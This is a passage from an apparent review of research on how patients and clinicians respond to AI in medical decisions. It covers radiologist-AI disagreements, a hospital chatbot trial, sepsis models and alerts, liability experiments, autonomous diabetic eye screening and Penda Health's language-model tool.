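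Even the smallest use of AI lowered willingness compared with a doctor who used none, as the baseline explanation predicts. But the doctor who used no AI said they would rely only on personal experience and manual review, which may have sounded unusually attentive. At the other extreme, few real doctors would tell a patient, "I decided to follow the AI's plan completely." Both statements probably made the differences larger than they would be in a clinic.

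Participants preferred the medical model at every level, although the gap in the middle row could be due to chance. The medical model's description sometimes also mentioned guidelines or authoritative databases, so its advantage may not come from the name alone. If these sources contributed, that would support the validation argument, because they suggest that someone has already approved the knowledge behind the advice. There was no clear evidence that a medical model made people more tolerant of a doctor who deferred to it.

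Jiang and colleagues give different regression estimates in their text and their table, and the averages above agree with the table. Participants recruited one another online, averaged about 30 years old and mostly had university degrees, so they may not represent the patients who most often see family doctors.

### When the radiologist overrules the AI

Doctors who check an AI system's output will sometimes disagree with it. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine the results of a scan for lung cancer. In three of the four versions, the radiologist reported a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1% to 2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The radiologist worked alone in one of these and agreed with an AI system in another. In the third, the AI measured the nodule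 at 9 millimetres, put the risk at 5% to 15% and recommended immediate further imaging.

In the fourth version, the radiologist and the AI swapped positions, and the radiologist was the one who wanted immediate imaging. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose which test they would have:

| | Agreement with radiologist | Chose the radiologist's recommendation |
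|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist alone** | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| **Radiologist agrees with AI** | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| **Radiologist recommends more testing than AI** | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| **Radiologist recommends less testing than AI** | 4.01 | 47.9% |

The radiologist gave the same opinion in the first, second and fourth rows, but hearing that a machine's assessment was more worrying reduced the share of people who followed that opinion by 15 percentage points. People also gave this radiologist a lower overall rating. There was no such penalty, on average, when the radiologist's assessment was the more worrying one.

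People here sided with whichever opinion called for more testing, so they don't seem to have been defending human judgement. Nurek and Kostopoulou's participants similarly preferred a doctor who followed a computer's advice to test for serious disease. Madanay and colleagues found that people who generally want as much medical care as possible strongly favoured the more cautious radiologist. People who generally prefer to avoid treatment disagreed with that radiologist more than others did, but they didn't give extra support to the one who resisted the AI's call for more tests. They may have thought the AI was more accurate, or the possibility of cancer may have frightened them.

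This gives clinicians a reason to add tests the AI left out, but not to cancel ones it recommended unnecessarily. A radiologist who adds a test loses little, but one who cancels a test the AI recommended may lose the patient's confidence. If radiologists respond to that pressure, they will still catch cancers the AI missed, but they will overrule fewer of its false alarms. Patients would then have unnecessary scans and biopsies even though a human had reviewed every result.

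Agreement with the AI neither helped nor harmed the radiologist, a milder result than Reis and colleagues' advertisements would suggest. Perhaps people mind AI less when they see a specific result that a named specialist has confirmed. The scenario gave no accuracy figures for the AI or the radiologist. Participants weren't selected for high risk of lung cancer, and people with more reason to fear it might react more strongly.

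### A chatbot before the appointment

In all of these experiments, people imagined being patients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, studied real patients at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in 2025, the hospital's booking system randomly gave some outpatients access to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot discussed their symptoms and reminded them that clinical decisions should follow their physician's recommendations. Every patient in the analysis saw a physician, so the experiment added AI to ordinary care without removing the clinician. The main comparison covered 11,666 visits. Patients had chatbot access before about half of these visits, and used it before 17% of that half.

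In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access intended to comply fully with the physician's advice, compared with 90% of those without. Patients with access also found communication with the physician less smooth, by 2 percentage points. Fewer of them were very satisfied (83.3%, compared with about 86%), but Chen and colleagues describe only the differences in communication and compliance as statistically significant.

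These figures are uncertain because only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those with chatbot access. The drop in compliance is also suspiciously large. If only the 17% who used the chatbot changed their minds, compliance among them would have to fall by about 32 points to produce a 5.5-point fall across the whole group. Users may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would make the result more plausible, but the two groups of respondents may also have differed from the start.

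Hospital records showed that patients with access to the chatbot were about as likely as the others to attend their appointment, buy the prescribed medicines and complete the ordered tests. What patients said they would do therefore differed from what they did, and the same might be true in any of the imagined scenarios. Access to a chatbot may have made patients more willing to question their physician without making them less likely to follow the physician's advice.

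Access to the chatbot did change physicians' decisions, reducing the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points (from about 87%) and raising the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points (from about 23%). Both changes matched the chatbot's advice, which usually included warnings about medicines but recommended tests without any warning 94.5% of the time it discussed them. Total spending did not change significantly.

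Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 80.6% said they had told the physician they had used it, so many of these appointments could have worked as an informal human check. But the physicians were not independent of the AI's advice, because it had already shaped what their patients asked for. Prescribing and testing changed more among physicians who considered patients' outside knowledge helpful, and less among those who believed that patients should strictly follow a physician's recommendations. Some physicians may have used the chatbot's advice to correct their own habits, since overprescribing is common in China, while others may have just given patients what they asked for. The records can't show which decisions were better.

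## Interviews, surveys and experiments with clinicians

Clinicians would do the human check that patients ask for, and most of all they want to keep making the decision themselves. Their reasons overlap with patients' but are more practical. They want advice that fits the way they already work, they know things about the patient that are missing from the record, and they expect to be blamed if something goes wrong.

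Clinicians wanted to stay in charge before today's language models existed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 758 people in 39 countries for *Acceptance of clinical artificial intelligence among physicians and medical students*. Of these, 68% disagreed that AI would become a surrogate physician, though they thought it should assist with decisions. Only 20% had used clinical AI. Most American clinicians have now used AI at work, according to the West Health-Gallup survey, and clinicians in recent studies still want the final say, so inexperience probably doesn't explain this preference.

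### When the AI departs from the guideline

Sepsis treatment shows how clinicians weigh a guideline against an AI's advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the guideline, doctors first give a patient with low blood pressure intravenous fluids, then vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) if the fluids aren't enough. The guideline also calls for adapting treatment to the patient, and practice varies a lot.

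Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, tested a model trained on the records of 18,143 patients. It assigns a patient to one of 750 states and recommends whichever of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses it estimates will do most to prevent death. The fixed list makes it more constrained than a language model writing a plan, but nobody approves its recommendation for a particular patient in advance.

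The researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients taken from real records. They made the first decision without AI and the other three with it. The researchers deliberately picked moments at which the model disagreed with what most doctors had done for similar patients. They found four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
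| **Ignored** | 7 | Never changed a decision because of it |
| **Negotiated** | 12 | Took some parts and rejected or postponed others |
| **Considered** | 3 | Accepted it when unsure, dismissed it when confident |
| **Trusted** | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

A clinician who negotiated might agree to start a vasopressor but add fluids, or accept both treatments but delay one for a couple of hours. Even this group made half of its decisions without any influence from the AI. Overall, participants chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% of the time when they didn't, so the advice brought few of them to full agreement.

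Eight of the 24 clinicians said they expected the AI to follow the guideline. When it recommended going straight to vasopressors, one said, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Another began to lose faith in the system when it suggested vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure seemed fine. The AI may have been right, since some evidence favours starting vasopressors early, and nobody can know which treatment would have been best for these patients. But the clinicians judged the AI by the written guideline and counted departures from it against the AI.

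In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) took five physicians and advanced practice providers through another imagined case of sepsis. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for the first round of fluids and for choosing antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, where it would merely repeat the protocol. They were more open to it for harder decisions, such as which vasopressor to use or whether to add a steroid, often on condition that they could trust the data.

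Five people are too few to establish a general pattern. If other clinicians feel the same way, though, AI advice would be of little use to them, because they don't need it when it follows the protocol and don't believe it when it doesn't.

Several of Sivaraman and colleagues' participants said that their trust would depend on how researchers had tested the system, and some wanted a randomised trial. This supports the validation argument more directly than anything patients said in the earlier experiments. But participants also expected to keep using their own judgment in individual cases after a successful trial. One clinician, however, would apparently give up the human check, but only if the AI agreed with his or her own past decisions 95% of the time. The system could then simply run, this participant suggested, and the doctor wouldn't have to wake up at night.

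### What the record leaves out

Eleven of the 24 participants said they would want to go to the bedside before deciding. They might raise the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, or look at the heart and blood vessels with ultrasound. Others mentioned how ill a patient looks. The AI had none of this information, and one participant thought it unfair to expect equally reliable advice from it.

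This is the clinicians' version of uniqueness neglect, except that clinicians can often name the missing fact. It is also easier to solve, because a hospital could record the result of the leg test and give it to the model. But one clinician held the broader view that estimates from whole populations are a poor guide to individual patients, and more data of this sort wouldn't address that objection.

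Rules also leave out information. The stroke score ignores a recent fall, for instance, but a doctor can read its six inputs and see that falls are not among them. With a learned model, it is harder to tell what the doctor needs to add. One participant had assumed that a sepsis recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein near the heart. The on-screen explanation instead cited a change in a blood test for kidney function, and the clinician spent extra effort trying to guess what the advice was based on.

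The record can also be wrong. An emergency physician told Darla and colleagues that recorded vital signs contain a "ridiculous amount" of garbage. A nurse who sees an implausible blood pressure can measure it again, while a model may treat the reading as accurate.

The participants in the sepsis experiment had no bedside knowledge of the patients, so such knowledge can't have been the whole reason they rejected the AI. They saw the same kind of recorded data as the model, plus a short description of the patient, and seven of them still never changed a decision. Clinicians may be right that they know more than the AI when they are on the ward, but they may also be quick to dismiss it when they lack that advantage.

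### Whether understanding the AI changes decisions

Darla and colleagues also ran a survey at Emory Healthcare, a hospital system in Atlanta, between February and April 2025. Of the 57 clinicians who answered, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

The first two figures are for statements about different things, so the 32-point gap between them doesn't really support the researchers' inference that trust depends on transparency. A clinician could think that today's AI is unreliable and that no explanation would make it better, yet still agree that people trust what they understand. Another could find AI reliable and still want explanations. The 79% is best read as a measure of what clinicians believe about trust, which may differ from how they behave.

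Sivaraman and colleagues showed clinicians some AI recommendations as text only, and others with a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. With the chart, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and 1.08 points higher for how much it helped their confidence. But they agreed with its recommendations about as often as they did without the chart.

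A good explanation should make people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, so the explanations may have worked even though the rate of agreement didn't change. One clinician went against a recommendation after failing to see why a low result on the kidney test would favour fluids over vasopressors, which is what a reviewer is supposed to do. The experiment had no correct answers to compare decisions with, so it can't show whether the explanations improved them.

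Explanations also take effort to read, which adds work to a review even when the advice changes nothing. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale when they saw a ranked chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI. Some who ignored the advice were still left less sure of their own decision.

The Emory clinicians cared about effort too. When rating what matters in introducing an AI tool, they scored not disrupting their work highest (4.47 out of 5), slightly ahead of good patient outcomes (4.35) and fit with clinical judgment (4.11). The differences are small, but clinicians may turn down a tool for reasons unrelated to its reasoning. One nurse expected colleagues to avoid even a great tool if it was awkward or needed extra clicks.

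Their trust fell as patients got sicker. For a stable patient on a ward, 75% would trust AI, compared with 47% for a patient who was deteriorating and 44% for one who was critically ill. Pew's respondents also wanted more human involvement where a mistake could do more harm. This partly conflicts with the views of the five Emory clinicians who welcomed AI for the harder decisions in sepsis. Perhaps clinicians want help with complicated decisions but don't want to depend on AI when a patient could die within hours, although sepsis often involves both situations.

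The survey was small and its respondents were self-selected. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, flyers and word of mouth at one academic institution, so they couldn't calculate a response rate. Only 22 of the 57 respondents had used AI in clinical practice. The 95% confidence interval for the 47% runs from 35% to 60%, so a majority of similar clinicians might find AI reliable. Several of the researchers also work on the clinical trial that supplied the alerts for their interviews, and they acknowledge that this could have led them to present AI favourably.

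### Approving an order or cancelling it

Those interviews, with six nurses and five physicians and advanced practice providers, included a test of how much control clinicians want. The researchers showed them two mock alerts about replacing a patient's saline drip with a different fluid, which an AI system had linked to better survival in similar patients. One alert had buttons to accept or reject the change. In the other, the computer had already changed the order, and the clinician would have to cancel the change.

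Ten of the 11 clinicians preferred to accept or reject a change before it took effect, rather than only being able to override it afterwards. Members of the public hardly distinguished between approval and override in the West Health-Gallup poll, but clinicians seem to care about the difference a great deal. With only an override, they would have to notice the change during a busy shift. The mock alerts also made the difference much easier to see than a poll question does.

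Clinicians' preference may not be best for patients. Darla and colleagues point out that people tend to follow optional alerts less often than intrusive ones, so a busy team could miss good advice. If the advice is nearly always right, having the computer change the order could save lives, but if it is often wrong, the extra click is a useful safeguard.

Eight of the 11 also preferred an alert that didn't mention AI to one that attributed the advice to an algorithm. Some said they were tired of the term. But the alert that didn't mention AI also gave clinical reasoning for the advice, which may have mattered more to them than the missing label. Each pair of alerts differed in more than one way, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order, so the test can't show which explanation is right.

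If the alert had no AI label, the nurse couldn't tell patients that AI was used in their care, which most adults in Pew's survey wanted providers to do. The nurse might also mistake the advice for an ordinary guideline reminder and check it less carefully than a machine-learning model's output deserves.

### Looking up a dose and tracing a decision

Clinicians can ask a language model for a full treatment plan or just for facts. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, a Stanford University study, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 US clinicians work through two difficult cases based on real patients. In one, a woman with transplanted lungs, pneumonia, poor kidney function and a severe penicillin allergy needed a new antibiotic. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts, such as doses, guidelines and reasons to avoid a drug, instead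 of asking for a full plan.

One hospital doctor described it as a faster version of UpToDate, a reference database that many clinicians use. Another worked out a complete antibiotic plan aloud and only then asked the model about the dose of one drug in kidney disease. The answer ran to several paragraphs and included alternative treatments, but the doctor stopped reading on reaching the dose. Clinicians skimmed the answer in this way in 70% of encounters. (With 12 clinicians and two cases each, these percentages describe 24 encounters at most.)

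Several participants said that the model could do deeper analysis but that they deliberately limited it, to keep control or to avoid too much text. In effect, they had reversed the human check, with the clinician making the plan and the AI supplying a missing fact or confirming that the plan was acceptable. Patients would probably approve, since Schaffernak and colleagues found more trust in doctors who reached a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion.

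But a language model generates a dose the same way it generates any other text, and it writes a new answer each time. An entry in a reference database stays the same for every reader until an editor changes it, so colleagues can notice a mistake and report it. Clinicians who use the model as a quicker reference book may trust it as much as the book without the same reason to, and they can easily miss a wrong number when they are skimming for it.

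When the researchers asked five of the 12 clinicians to write a note about the patient, as if to a specialist colleague, and give it to the model as its prompt, those five read the model's advice more critically. They checked whether the model had identified the main problem and the limits on treatment. One objected to the order of the advice because it listed an assessment as a step when it should have told the doctor to give oxygen. These five were different people from the other seven and had closer guidance, so the note may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that clinicians review advice more carefully when they have asked for an opinion rather than a fact.

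Clinicians in the study then saw 14 designs for presenting a recommendation, including tables, scores, sliders and a diagram that ruled out antibiotics one by one, for example because a drug doesn't work in the lungs. They liked designs that showed every factor at once and preferred diagrams resembling a clinical pathway (a flowchart that hospitals use to standardise care) to written explanations. "I can trace the reasoning instead of guessing how it got there," one said of the diagram.

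That remark is about the closest these interviews come to comparing rule-based and generated advice, and it supports the argument about inspection. However, the clinicians were comparing formats, and the content in all of them came from AI. One design gave the antibiotic linezolid a score of 99, which looks like a points total, but a doctor can't check a total without knowing how to add it up. A reader can also follow every branch of a diagram without learning whether those branches produced the recommendation or the AI drew them afterwards. Cadario and colleagues found that a short explanation was enough to make laypeople more willing to use an algorithm. Clinicians know far more medicine and could spot a false statement in the diagram, but a familiar layout might still make them trust the advice more than they should.

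They were much less keen on probabilities. "I don't know what to do with a 63% confidence," one said, and another called such figures "fake-precise". A third, shown a ranked list of diagnoses, asked which one the model would actually choose. This preference for a definite answer may be part of the appeal of threshold-based advice. A doctor who knows only a patient's annual stroke risk still has to work out what to prescribe, whereas a cut-off reflects a committee's decision about how much risk is enough. The drawback for a human check is that a definite answer hides the model's uncertainty, which could help a reviewer decide which recommendations need the most attention.

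### Activity tips and exercise prescriptions

Clinicians also accept AI for some tasks and not others. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling reviewed a year of activity, sleep and blood pressure data for imaginary patients, with and without language-model summaries, and adjusted each patient's exercise plan. They then used a chatbot to explore the data.

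Several participants said that AI could suggest tips for being more active, such as standing up during phone calls, but shouldn't prescribe exercise. They said that prescribing a programme for someone at risk of heart disease requires screening and specialist knowledge. The system they tried gave neither tips nor prescriptions, so they were describing what they would accept without having seen such advice.

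The risk of harm explains part of this line, since standing up during a call is unlikely to injure anyone. A wish to protect their own work may explain some of it too. Prescribing exercise is these professionals' main skill, and two of them thought that AI could help general practitioners, who have less training in it. They may have meant, reasonably, that AI is better than an untrained doctor but worse than a specialist. They may also have been more relaxed about automating other people's work. Not everyone agreed on the line. One participant wanted to be able to ask the chatbot to redo a patient's programme if the patient took up football, and two of the 16 already used generative AI to help with exercise prescriptions.

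In the same study, one participant noticed that a summary had described a patient as having stage 1 or stage 2 high blood pressure when the readings didn't meet the cut-offs. Because the cut-offs are published, anyone who knows them can catch this mistake in seconds. There is no equivalent cut-off for an exercise programme that is slightly too hard for a particular patient. Reviewers are therefore probably worse at catching errors in open-ended decisions, where generated advice offers something new, than in decisions that a rule already covers.

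Most participants found the summaries useful, and the average trust rating was 4.27 out of 5. Those who trusted a summary more also tended to be more confident in the plan they made after reading it, although the researchers didn't assess whether the plans were better. Many read the summary first and then checked it against the charts. This saves time, but patients found the opposite order reassuring. One participant thought the chatbot might make it possible to skip the raw data.

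### Who takes the blame

Clinicians have their own reason to want control, because they can be held responsible for an AI system's mistakes. A patient wants someone to answer for a mistake, and the clinician who reviewed the advice is the obvious candidate. Lawton and colleagues (2024) raise this worry in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. A liability sink is someone who absorbs the blame for a system's errors. A doctor could be blamed for signing the order, even though the hospital chose the software and a company built it.

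Clinicians who quickly sign off on AI-generated advice take responsibility for a decision they don't control. They therefore have reason to want either enough time and information to review the advice properly or no part in the decision.

Fear of blame can also make the check worse. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI system and is 70% sure that her own plan is the right one. Exactly one of the two plans is right, and the wrong one will harm the patient. Suppose also that if harm follows, there is a 20% chance that a court will blame her if she followed the AI, but a 60% chance if she overruled it. (All of these figures are invented.) Her risk of blame is then:

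Follow the AI: 0.70 × 0.20 = 14%

Overrule the AI: 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

Following the AI is safer for the doctor, although it raises the patient's risk of harm from 30% to 70%. On these figures, overruling the AI is safer for her only if she is more than 75% sure of her own plan, but it is better for the patient once she is more than 50% sure. She has examined the advice and thinks it is wrong, so following it isn't automation bias. But letting an error through to protect herself still weakens the check, as missing the error would.

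It is uncertain whether courts would treat doctors this way, but experiments with potential jurors give some indication. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged the physician's liability.

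When the AI recommended standard care, accepting its advice reduced the physician's risk of liability compared with rejecting it. A physician who rejected that advice was going against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended something unusual, jurors gave no similar protection to a physician who rejected the advice, even though that physician gave standard care. The title of *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) is consistent with these findings.

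Following a guideline is normally a good defence in a lawsuit, and that alone could make a careful doctor more comfortable with rule-based advice than with an AI-generated plan. If an AI system's disagreement weakens that defence, the doctor may be worse off for having consulted it. Patients in Madanay and colleagues' experiment also judged a radiologist harshly who recommended less testing than the AI did, though they were rating their agreement with the radiologist, not deciding a lawsuit.

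Participants in Tobia and colleagues' experiment read a scenario online, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and most complaints never reach a jury. The experiment also took place before doctors could ask a language model for a plan. A jury might be less forgiving of a doctor who followed a chatbot known to invent facts than of one who followed a specialised medical system.

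The interviews contain only hints that clinicians think about liability. One of Rahdari and colleagues' participants liked the pathway diagrams because they would make it possible to explain a decision step by step. Darla and colleagues list concern about accountability as one of several possible reasons for preferring alerts that don't mention AI. Most participants talked about control, reasoning and the patient in front of them. They may not think much about lawsuits, or they may not want to give self-protection as a reason in an interview.

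A hospital could test whether clinicians want to approve an AI system's recommendations because they fear blame or because they believe they know the patient better. It could accept full responsibility for any harm from the recommendations, whether or not a clinician overruled them, and see whether clinicians still insisted on approving each one. Those who mainly feared blame should become more willing to let the system act without their approval, and also more willing to overrule it when they disagreed. Those who believe they know the patient better would presumably want to approve its recommendations as much as before.

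## Adoption of systems already in use

In surveys and interviews, patients preferred doctors who used a calculator to doctors who used AI, and clinicians judged AI's advice against written guidelines. These preferences do not seem to determine how people respond to systems already in use. Clinicians have not responded more readily to sepsis alerts from a published rule than to those from a learned model. Systems that work without a clinician have few users so far, as these preferences would predict, but there is little sign that patients are refusing them.

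### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis can kill within hours, so many hospitals run software that scans patients' records for early signs of it. One long-standing rule counts signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), the body's general reaction to infection or injury. It has four criteria:

- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
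- a white-cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre of blood, or more than 10% immature cells

An alert usually fires when a patient meets two of these criteria. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.4°C, a heart rate of 96, 18 breaths a minute and a white-cell count of 11,000. She meets the first two criteria, and she could confirm this as easily as she confirmed her stroke score. But a patient with flu could meet the same two, and someone who has just climbed the stairs could briefly meet those for heart rate and breathing. The signs may not have to occur at the same time. Roberts, Akbar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, describe an alert that counted any signs within 24 hours.

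Hospitals often add a condition to reduce false alarms, with limited success. One Turkish hospital's alert also required low blood pressure, but only 33 of the 165 patients it fired for had a diagnosis of sepsis or septic shock (Eren, Tekdos and colleagues, 2016, abstract for the *36th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*). Alerts can also repeat for the same patient. In a Michigan children's intensive care unit, 895 automated sepsis alerts fired for 406 patients over three months, and 54% were repeats, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*.

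Clinicians dismiss many other alerts that follow simple rules, such as a warning that a patient is allergic to a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, gives override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers an emergency department where physicians overrode 64% of 102,887 medication alerts, with rates of 69% for the least severely ill patients and 57% for the most severely ill.

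Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In one study in the review, clinicians overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and assessors considered 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. Doctors can see the rule behind an alert, so they can tell at once when it has missed something. This may help them reject bad advice quickly, but it doesn't make them want more of that advice.

Machine-learning models can also produce too many false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model is part of a record system that many US hospitals use. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, independent researchers found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

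One problem with the Epic model was that it relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, and an alert adds little once a doctor has ordered a blood culture. The model's reported accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing would score 50%.

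Clinicians responded very differently to another learned model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals over two years and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians recorded an evaluation of 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%.

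| | Steps open to inspection | Share of alerts that were right | Clinicians' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIRS plus a sign of organ failure** | Yes | Under 20% of patients with an alert | Frustration and little trust |
| **Epic Sepsis Model** | No | 12% | 13% acknowledged at one health system |
| **TREWS** | No | 38% of evaluated alerts | 89% evaluated |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the hospitals differed and evaluating an alert takes more effort than acknowledging it. Still, the pattern matches how often the alerts were right, not whether anyone could inspect the steps behind them. To find one case of sepsis, a doctor would have to investigate about eight Epic alerts, at least five patients flagged by the open rule, or between two and three evaluated TREWS alerts.

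Henry and colleagues also interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a hospital that had replaced a SIRS-based alert with TREWS. All of them preferred TREWS. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another blood test even after the physician had ruled out sepsis. Most couldn't explain how the new system's logic differed from the old one's, and some wrongly believed that the new system, like the old one, checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits.

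These clinicians didn't think knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved, hearing colleagues recommend it, and learning which patients its developers had tested it on. This supports the validation argument and counts against the idea that clinicians need to inspect an AI system's steps before they will use it.

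However, doctors could check a TREWS alert by examining the patient, because the developers had followed clinicians' feedback and made the system wait for a sign of organ failure before alerting anyone. The intensive care clinicians who rejected AI's treatment advice in the 2023 experiment had no patient to examine. An alert also requires less of a doctor than a treatment recommendation does, since the doctor can respond by taking a closer look.

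The interviews come from one hospital where adoption was already high and staff had helped to adjust the software. The paper's affiliations include Bayesian Health, a company that sells clinical AI. The evidence that TREWS saves lives is weaker than the evidence that clinicians use it. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed, but clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

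### Eye screening without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices a change in vision, so American guidelines recommend an eye examination every year, but many people don't have one. According to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, 50% to 60% of people with diabetes on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, had an annual examination in one study. The figure is 30% to 40% in smaller health systems and low-income urban populations.

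In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to diagnose diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. No clinician reviews the images before the patient gets the result.

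Several features made this acceptable to regulators and medical organisations. The software only detects whether the disease has passed a set level of severity, and doesn't write advice. The developers also tested it in a prospective trial of 900 patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* adds that the developers registered the trial in advance and tested whether accuracy varied by race, ethnicity or sex. The American Diabetes Association cited the evidence in its 2020 standards of care, when it first supported autonomous AI for this examination.

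Patients who test positive go on to a specialist, so a human check does follow, but only for them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people screened have disease serious enough for referral. At the trial's accuracy, the results would be:

| | Software refers the patient | Software does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| **Disease present (100)** | 87 | 13 |
| **Disease absent (900)** | 84 | 816 |

The specialist would see 171 people and find that 84 did not need to be seen. Nobody would check the other 829, including the 13 whose disease the software had missed, until their next examination. This arrangement catches false alarms but not missed cases. It can still be better than having no eye examination, which gives a patient no chance of an early diagnosis.

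The manufacturer accepts liability by contract for the software's results, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This fits the prediction that hospitals would relax the human check once someone else accepted responsibility. But the system also had trial evidence, so its approval can't show whether liability or accuracy mattered more.

Approval has not led to wide use. American clinics have had a billing code for AI-based screening since 2021, but fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes were screened this way between 2019 and 2023, according to an analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. The manufacturer has reported use in more than 1,000 clinics, but that figure doesn't include the number of patients screened at each clinic.

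Patients' dislike of AI is unlikely to be the main reason for such low use. Nearly half the people in Robertson and colleagues' experiment chose an AI clinic, far more than the share of patients screened by AI in practice. Most patients can't choose a system their clinic hasn't bought. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which more young people with diabetes had their eyes screened and followed up the result when researchers offered them AI screening.

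Removing the clinician may even have helped. Before autonomous AI, some clinics sent photographs to specialists at a remote centre, who read them later. Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, say this did little to increase the number of examinations. It provided the human review that people say they want, but patients had to wait for the answer. Goldstein and colleagues all worked for Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, and so did at least one of Wolf's co-authors.

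Practical obstacles can limit the use of AI even when a clinician remains in charge. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, discusses a trial in which clinicians used an AI stethoscope less over time and blamed the difficulty of fitting it into their work. They detected atrial fibrillation about 3.5 times as often in patients they examined with it as in similar patients in the comparison group, though StatsChat points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. The device may have worked, and clinicians evidently stopped using it for reasons other than distrust of its diagnoses.

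### A language model at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees to its electronic records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for some common conditions. Adherence to those guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Other quality programmes ran at the same time and probably contributed. Clinicians can evidently work well with rules they can inspect, but these rules covered too few of their patients' problems.

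In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in 100 randomly chosen cases. But clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct comments.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the model reviews it and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means the model found no concern. Yellow offers advice the clinician may choose to open. Red marks a possible danger, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

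Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits, and physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666. For the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement. They were nearly as likely as colleagues without the tool to finish a visit with a red warning unresolved, at 35% to 40% of visits. (The model also ran silently for those colleagues, so the researchers knew which warnings they would have seen.)

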